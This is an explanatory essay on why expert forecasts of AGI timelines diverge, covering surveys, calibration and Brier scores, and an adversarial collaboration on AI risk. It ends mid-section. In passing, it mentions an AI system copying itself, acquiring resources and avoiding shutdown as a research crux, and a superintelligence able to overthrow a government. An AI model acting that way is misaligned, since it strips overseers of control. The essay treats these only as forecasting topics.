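# How confident to be about AI forecasts when the experts disagree

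## What are AI researchers split over, and what does it mean to be calibrated?

People in the field use the word "timelines" for forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though almost every forecaster defines it slightly differently. The forecasts come from surveys of researchers, standing panels, public prediction sites, small groups that build mathematical models of AI progress, and the heads of AI companies. Forecasters have disagreed for years. At the end of 2026, some expect AI to take over AI research during 2027, while others expect AI to outperform professionals at desk work around the middle of the century.

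### The range at the end of 2026

The broadest recent evidence is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveyed superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in public tournaments. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's forecast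 was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

It is tempting to shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", and that is slightly wrong. The year 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI comes this century at all. Multiplying through gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, with even odds only in the later 2050s. (The sum is rough, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

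The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts much earlier dates. Its April report, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), gives forecasts for the "automated coder" milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. In the group's August report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of reaching the same milestone by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought were too confident.

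METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then reported on how much AI was speeding up research inside the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with much shorter timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, a condition that is not part of the LEAP question. Less than three months earlier, even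 Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up as large as METR's estimate by November at under 4%.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much to rely on METR's report because the public version lacks the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted, as the newsletter writer Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The report changed his own view only slightly, since he had expected something like it. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led AI safety work at OpenAI, gave an estimate for a more drastic event. He sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, there could be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government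 within a year, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*.

Laboratory leaders have mostly sided with the early dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years off. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May. (Other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecasts, as the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes.) He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes testing for it by training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity. Hassabis acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take AI seriously,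 which makes it harder to treat his dates as plain statements of what he believes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027.

Forecasts on the public site Metaculus fall between those of the laboratories and the LEAP panel. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, has later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, gives the survey's medians as 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

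Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the most useful person to compare with Kokotajlo because both have estimated the probability of the same event. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation of 27 November in which Kokotajlo gave more than 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself through many rounds on a fixed stock of computing power before the gains run out. Erdil does not think the evidence supports much confidence that it can.

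Some sceptics dispute the measurements without offering a date. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research task OpenAI's systems could finish with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, while METR's November report covered only Anthropic. So the two most important pieces of late-2026 evidence support different conclusions and describe different companies.

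### How the dates have moved

Nearly everyone's forecasts for AGI have moved closer since 2020. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. He also cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign of AGI arriving in the next 30 years, and perhaps not this century. Many sceptics now predict 10 to 20 years.

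Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 a few years ago, then moved later, and has recently moved earlier again. Erdil had forecast the full automation of remote work for 2045 before he gave 2040 for full automation. When experts on the LEAP panel were asked twice, nine months apart, how large an effect AI will have had on society by 2040, their average expectation rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale.

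None of this has closed the gap between forecasts. It has probably shrunk in years, since few people now talk about the next century, but it may have grown relative to the time remaining. Dates one and fourteen years away require very different plans, perhaps more so than dates 15 and 40 years away did.

### What a forecast is

A credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 100%. A forecast of when something will happen needs a credence for each possible date, and together these form a distribution. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. The 80% interval runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%, leaving a 20% chance for everything outside it.

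Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier in 2026, which Ord reproduces in the Forethought essay, shows how much uncertainty a single-year forecast leaves out. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The median is later than the most likely year because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Ord forecast a different milestone, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median was 2038, with an interval from 3 to 100 years.

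Ord imagines a policymaker who looks at Kokotajlo's curve and concludes that he has no idea when AGI will arrive. Ord thinks this understates how informative the curve is, but finds it a much better summary than "four years", which most people would hear as three to five. A curve this wide also means that AGI in 2035 would not refute either Kokotajlo or Erdil. Two people with medians eight years apart can agree that a wide range of dates is possible and differ only in how they distribute probability across it. For the one event to which they both gave a probability, Kokotajlo said something over 50% and Erdil said about 20%, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference.

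### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score, the usual measure for individual forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

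Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which is the uncertainty in the event itself, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% scores 0.21 on average, while saying 90% scores 0.25, no better than saying 50%.

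A single forecast shows almost nothing about calibration. When a perfectly calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about three in ten of them won't happen, so one miss is no sign of a fault. Ten forecasts are not much better. If someone's "70%" events really happen only half the time, seven or more out of ten will still come true about 17% of the time, by luck. It takes roughly a hundred forecasts before the difference between 50% and 70% is hard to miss.

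This is a serious problem for AGI forecasts, because AGI arrives only once and nobody can yet mark anyone's date right or wrong. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. If companies deliberately slow down, the AI Futures dates for 2027 can never be scored fairly. Smaller questions do resolve, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete by the end of the year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Skill at these smaller questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

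Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 24 days in every 100, a forecaster who says 24% each morning is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her colleague says 80% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of them. On the other 80 days he says 10%, and it rains on 8. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his average Brier score is better, about 0.10 compared with her 0.18, because he distinguishes wet days from dry ones while she always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. A very wide distribution over AGI dates risks being similarly uninformative. It may be as much as the evidence supports, or it may be a way to avoid being proved wrong.

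### Experts, peers and outsiders

No one is an expert on all the evidence about when AGI will come. An engineer at a laboratory sees unreleased systems, an economist knows how slowly firms adopt new tools, and someone who builds forecasting models may know more than either about how trends break. "Expert" here means anyone whose training or work gives them direct knowledge of some part of the evidence, which is roughly how the Forecasting Research Institute chooses its panel.

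Peers are people with roughly equal evidence, ability and care on the question at issue, so two people can be peers on how fast computing power will grow but not on how fast hospitals will adopt AI. Anthropic's researchers and METR's investigators have seen things that Naam and the LEAP panel have not, so the two groups are not peers on the pace of research inside Anthropic. But unequal information cannot explain all disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions.

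An outsider is someone who must form a view without the training to fully judge the technical arguments. Most ministers, most people choosing a degree, and many scientists in other fields are outsiders.

An outsider with a twenty-year decision to make this winter can follow a summary of why Erdil doubts that AI will speed up its own development for long, and why Kokotajlo expects it to. But she cannot do the work needed to tell who is right, and she cannot check how well either has forecast AGI before, because there are no past cases. Kokotajlo would put the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 at better than even, while Erdil would put it at one in five. The median LEAP expert, asked in the spring about a different and arguably easier milestone, gave it about a one in five chance by 2039. If she picks the forecaster she finds most convincing, she is relying on judgement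 she doesn't have. She cannot avoid taking a position either, because both taking the twenty-year option and turning it down treat some of these dates as likelier than others.

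## How much of the split is disagreement about the same question?

An outsider comparing Kokotajlo with Erdil, or either of them with a survey, first has to check that their dates are for the same event, because often they aren't. Definitions differ, and the format in which a survey collects answers can shift them by decades. People with similar probability curves also give different dates because they quote different points on those curves. Accounting for all this still leaves plenty of disagreement, but less than the headline dates suggest.

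### Every task, or every occupation

The largest gap between two dates in this field comes from a single survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports what 2,778 researchers told the group AI Impacts in October 2023. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the "full automation of labor", which exists once people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concerned what is feasible rather than what anyone adopts.

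For tasks, the combined forecast of 1,714 people gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For occupations, the combined forecast of 774 people gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

These dates are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people can also do every occupation better. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. The people who forecast occupations probably did not just happen to be sceptics, because Grace and colleagues generally gave alternative versions of a question to different random groups. Slow adoption does not explain the gap either. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition excludes deployment.

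Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the difference. They point out that only people answering the question about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people forecasting full automation had also just considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have pushed their dates later, but nobody has run an experiment to isolate the effect.

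Read literally, the two answers imply that people will have AI that does everything better than they do, including AI research, but won't make full use of it for several generations. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect this, and probably very few do. It seems more likely that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question brought to their attention. The date for tasks does at least fit another of their answers. Grace and colleagues also asked how far each respondent's own area had already come towards human-level performance. When they projected that rate of progress forward, the median was 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for tasks than to the 93 for occupations.

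AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. The 50% dates from all four rounds are:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
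| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(For tasks in 2022, Portfolio gives 2059 where Grace and colleagues give 2060.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later, so the answers to the two questions can't both have reflected the same belief about AI progress. Since 2022, both dates have moved earlier in each round, which is much better evidence that researchers have changed their minds than any single date is of what they believe.

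The newest round also has limits. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that the survey draws its names from. The answers were almost two years old when they were published, so the 2042 figure does not show what AI researchers thought in late 2026.

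Differences between survey questions can hide a disagreement as well as exaggerate one. The LEAP panel's conditional median of 2050 looks close to the AI Impacts surveys' dates of 2042 and 2047. But LEAP left out mainly physical jobs and allowed the AI to cost more than a person, while the AI Impacts question covers every task and requires the machine to be cheaper. The AI Impacts milestone is harder on most counts, yet its respondents gave earlier dates. Either those researchers expect much faster progress than the LEAP panel does, or the wording has again affected the answers.

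### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half estimated the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

Both forms collect points on the same probability curve. Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20 years" when given the probability and "50%" when given the number of years. Yet for machines that outperform people at every task, answers from the group given fixed probabilities implied a 50% chance by 2040 (17 years from 2023), while answers from the group given fixed years implied 2057 (34 years). The published date of 2047 blends the two. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.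 Perhaps people lean on the numbers a form supplies, and a form that mentions 50 years makes the distant future seem like part of the normal range.

Neither form is obviously the right one. The choice matters little for comparisons over time, as long as the form stays the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the move towards earlier dates was real. The choice matters much more when comparing different surveys, because a 15-year difference between two medians may reflect only the form of the question.

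The 2047 date is also an aggregate, and may not match any respondent's answer. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. These probably matter most for distant dates. About half the respondents gave probabilities for years that were usually no more than 50 years ahead, so a date 93 years ahead depends partly on the shape of the fitted curves rather than on anything those respondents wrote.

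Wording can distort answers far more when the event seems unlikely. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in" some number and were shown the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison. That gap reflects how the question was asked rather than a disagreement between two schools of thought.

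### Different points on similar curves

Two people can hold nearly the same view and still sound opposed. Kokotajlo's long-tailed curve from earlier in 2026, for AI that matches top human experts, is an example. From it, he could truthfully have told one journalist that 2028 was the most likely year, another that such AI probably wouldn't arrive by then, and a third that there was a one in ten chance of waiting more than 25 years. In the Forethought essay, Ord also divides the curve by American presidential terms, with 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later.

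Ord thinks a substantial part of the dispute over timelines comes from people "describing different parts of the same elephant". Enthusiasts and people worried about catastrophe both talk about the next few years, because transformative AI that soon would matter enormously even if it isn't the most likely outcome. More conservative people say it is more likely to take 10 or 20 years than just a few. Both claims are true under Ord's own probability distribution, which gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. The same confusion affected coverage of the scenario *AI 2027*, which many outlets reported as a sharp prediction, although 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median date by the time he and his co-authors were writing it.

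In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but Ord observes that their three probability curves have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a lot.

Forecasters whose curves overlap can still disagree about the years that matter most for a decision. Kokotajlo's 28% for the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029, was close to the 20% Erdil later gave to an intelligence explosion before 2029. But by the time Erdil gave that estimate, Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was more likely than not. Definitions and choice of quotation can't explain that difference.

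### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

A wide spread of forecasts could mean that experts are confident in different answers or that they are all unsure in much the same way. Telling these apart requires knowing how unsure each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked LEAP's 339 experts many questions for which each gave a middle estimate, a low value that the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 25% chance of exceeding. They combined the answers to each question into one distribution and split its variance by source. Across all such questions, uncertainty within individuals made up 49% of the variation and disagreement between them 51%.

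Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, a rough measure of how far a typical outcome lies from the mean. When the panel's combined distribution gives each expert equal weight, the two parts add up exactly:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

In an invented example, expert A's curve for AGI has a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 4 years, while expert B's has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 12. The variance within individuals is the average of 4² = 16 and 12² = 144, which is 80. Their means lie 10 years on either side of 2040, so the variance between them is 10² = 100. The combined curve has a total variance of 180 and a standard deviation of √180, or about 13 years. Disagreement makes up 100/180 of the variance, about 56%, which is not far from what Murphy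 and colleagues found.

Suppose A and B argue until they agree on the mean, but each stays as unsure as before. The combined standard deviation falls from about 13.4 years to √80, or about 8.9. Their agreement removes more than half of the variance but only about a third of the standard deviation. Ignoring one of them is much more dangerous, because an outsider who listens only to A will plan around a standard deviation of 4 years, when the two experts together support one more than three times as large.

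The formula doesn't cleanly separate disagreement between experts from uncertainty within individuals. A is much surer than B, which is itself a disagreement, but the formula counts it as uncertainty within individuals. If two experts read a question differently, the formula also counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement between them. The 49% and 51% are averages over questions on topics such as electricity use and mathematics test scores, and there is no particular reason to expect the same proportions for AGI dates.

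In 2025, these experts disagreed widely on some individual questions. Murphy and colleagues asked them for the chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. If it happens, a forecast of 81% gets a Brier score of about 0.04 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.49. If it doesn't, the scores are about 0.66 and 0.09. So, unlike with the disagreement over AGI, it should eventually be clear which forecasts were better, unless people disagree about what counts as substantial help.

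The experts were just as divided about medicine. A quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, so most of the disagreement is among people in the same line of work.

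### A vote share mistaken for a probability

Murphy and colleagues also published a figure that seemed to measure how far the panel was from the heads of AI companies, but their first description of it was wrong. They had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outdoes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cancer cures on its own. Panel members then forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average forecast was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

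Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world will most closely mirror the rapid scenario, and others repeated it in that form. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), for instance, wrote on his blog in December that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of it.

But the experts had forecast a share of votes. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every member will vote for rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both would write 23%, so the published number can't distinguish them, even though the first gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning a majority on the panel and the second gives it a 23% chance. The same forecast could even reflect a chance as high as 46%, because a 46% chance that half the panel votes for rapid,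 with no votes for it otherwise, gives the same expected share.

The institute asked in this roundabout way because no instrument can measure whether progress was "rapid", but a vote in 2030 will give it a definite result against which to score the forecasts. Outside critics pointed out the error in November 2025, and by early December the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to events. This is weaker evidence against the early dates from AI companies than the original sentence was, because it doesn't show how likely the experts think rapid progress is. LEAP's later question about AGI avoids the problem by asking for the chance that most of the panel will agree.

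Critics also objected to the scenarios themselves. In the "slow" scenario, the slowest option, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Murphy and colleagues described this scenario as a plateau close to current abilities. Some people thought it had already arrived, while one critic considered it close to AGI. Anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, so the answers still have some meaning. But two experts who chose the same scenario may have expected quite different amounts of progress, because they disagreed about what AI could already do.

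### What remains when everyone gets the same question

Polls about AGI also show disagreement about the present. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews gave 103 researchers one definition of AGI: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody trained it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five, and 3.9% thought it impossible. An online poll this small is a poor guide to the balance of opinion in the field, but it does show that researchers given the same definition can still disagree about whether AGI already exists.

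At least part of the split is a dispute about what "AGI" means. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can all see where the cloud is, but once they climb into the mist they can't agree on when they entered it. Similarly, a definition that worked well enough when AGI seemed 30 years away can cause disagreement as AI gets closer to meeting it.

Differences in interpretation explain less of the spread when the question is about an extreme outcome. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed the 1,321 answers to one wording of this question. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.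 Researchers may disagree about what counts as disempowerment, but that can hardly explain such a wide range. The survey of December 2024 found no consensus either. Pooling three versions of the question, Portfolio reports that 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and their estimates varied much less, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the estimates probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys of experts, rather than independent judgements. An outsider who asks several chatbots may therefore find a consensus that doesn't exist among the people who study AI.

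Timelines also vary widely when everyone is asked the same question. In the individual forecasts that Grace and colleagues plotted for machines that outperform people at every task, some people were nearly certain it would happen within years, while others gave probabilities that rose slowly over the rest of the century and beyond. The uncertainty band around the combined forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, which makes the average opinion easier to estimate. The narrower band doesn't mean that opinions had converged.

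Experts may also disagree partly because some are forecasting what AI will be able to do while others are forecasting what it will do to the economy. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, separated the two in a survey of American adults and of staff at Anthropic, where the study was carried out. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of that link was very similar. So the two groups differ mainly over what AI will be able to do, and much less over what would follow for jobs. Neither group is an expert panel, and a company's own employees are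 an unusual sample, so the same may not hold for economists and engineers.

Interviews with specialists show more clearly where their forecasts diverge. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually change from an assistant into an autonomous developer. They also agreed that AI could in principle go on to improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about how soon this would happen. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts also diverge at this self-improvement stage.

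## Why do well-informed people go on disagreeing?

If Kokotajlo and Erdil are forecasting the same event and still disagree, it seems natural to give both sides more time, better reading material and a reason to listen to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 for the related question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In its forecasting tournament the year before, AI experts had rated that danger far higher than superforecasters had, and neither group had persuaded the other.

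### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. (The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.) The researchers recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts on AI or its risks. All 11 concerned participants were experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

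"Existential catastrophe" was defined narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Argument explains little of the concerned group's drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

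Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap. One was that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested this about the 2022 tournament, where many people were meeting arguments about AI extinction for the first time, among a dozen other questions. In 2023, participants each spent 25 to 100 hours on this one subject, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation. That seems right, because 25 hours is only about three working days, and people can repeat an argument accurately without the background to judge it.

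Different expectations for 2030 explained little of the disagreement between the two groups, while different expectations for the long run explained much more. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

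Over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, was 30%, compared with 40% in the concerned group. The sceptics spread that danger over many centuries, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. The groups gave similar probabilities of powerful AI by 2100 (90% and 88%), but they could still disagree about when it will arrive. Two people can both be 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100 and have medians of 2032 and 2075.

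The fourth explanation was that the groups see the world differently, well beyond AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of this too, but the study's design makes it hard to say where the difference comes from. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned participants were, so the groups differed in forecasting habits, training and social circles all at once. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more email, and wondered whether personality plays a part. The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. It also doesn't rule out that smaller groups, meeting in person for longer, would have converged.

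### What a good crux is worth

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, narrower questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the main one. Most of these questions will have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues gave each crux two scores, both as a percentage of the maximum possible. The "value of information" is how far one person can expect the answer to move their own belief. The "value of discrimination" is how far the answer can be expected to move two people's beliefs relative to each other.

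Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to a crux will lower her forecast to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it will raise it to 29.7%. These forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average 25%, because if she expected to end up less worried on balance, she should be less worried already. Rosenberg and colleagues rate a question like this as 5 to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the people in each group had a question that informative.

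Individuals could find questions whose answers would change their minds, but it was much harder to find one that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, or a group like it, will find before 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

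An invented example shows why the figure is so small. Anna puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and Ben puts it at 1%, a gap of 24 points. Anna gives the dangerous discovery a 20% chance, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 41% if it happened and lower it to 21% if it didn't. Ben gives the discovery a 10% chance, and would move to 4.6% if it happened and 0.6% if it didn't. The gap would therefore widen to 36.4 points with the discovery and narrow to 20.4 without it. If we set the chance of the discovery at 15%, the average of their estimates, the expected gap is 22.8 points, which is 5% smaller than the current one. All of that narrowing comes from their different expectations about the discovery. If they gave it the same chance, and Anna stayed more worried than Ben either way, the expected gap wouldn't shrink.

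The 5% also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. Anna was 25 times as worried as Ben before the discovery and would be about nine times as worried after it. They'd be much closer in proportion, even though the gap in points had grown.

The two groups were mostly unsure about different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Research that settles one group's doubts may therefore not change the other group's views. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities were weak cruxes for both groups. They should matter more in disputes about timelines, which are about AI's abilities.

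### Are present methods enough?

Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement over timelines to three questions: whether present methods can lead to AGI, how fast AI will improve once it helps develop itself, and how fast its abilities will spread through society. The list is reasonable, but the arguments on each side come from other sources.

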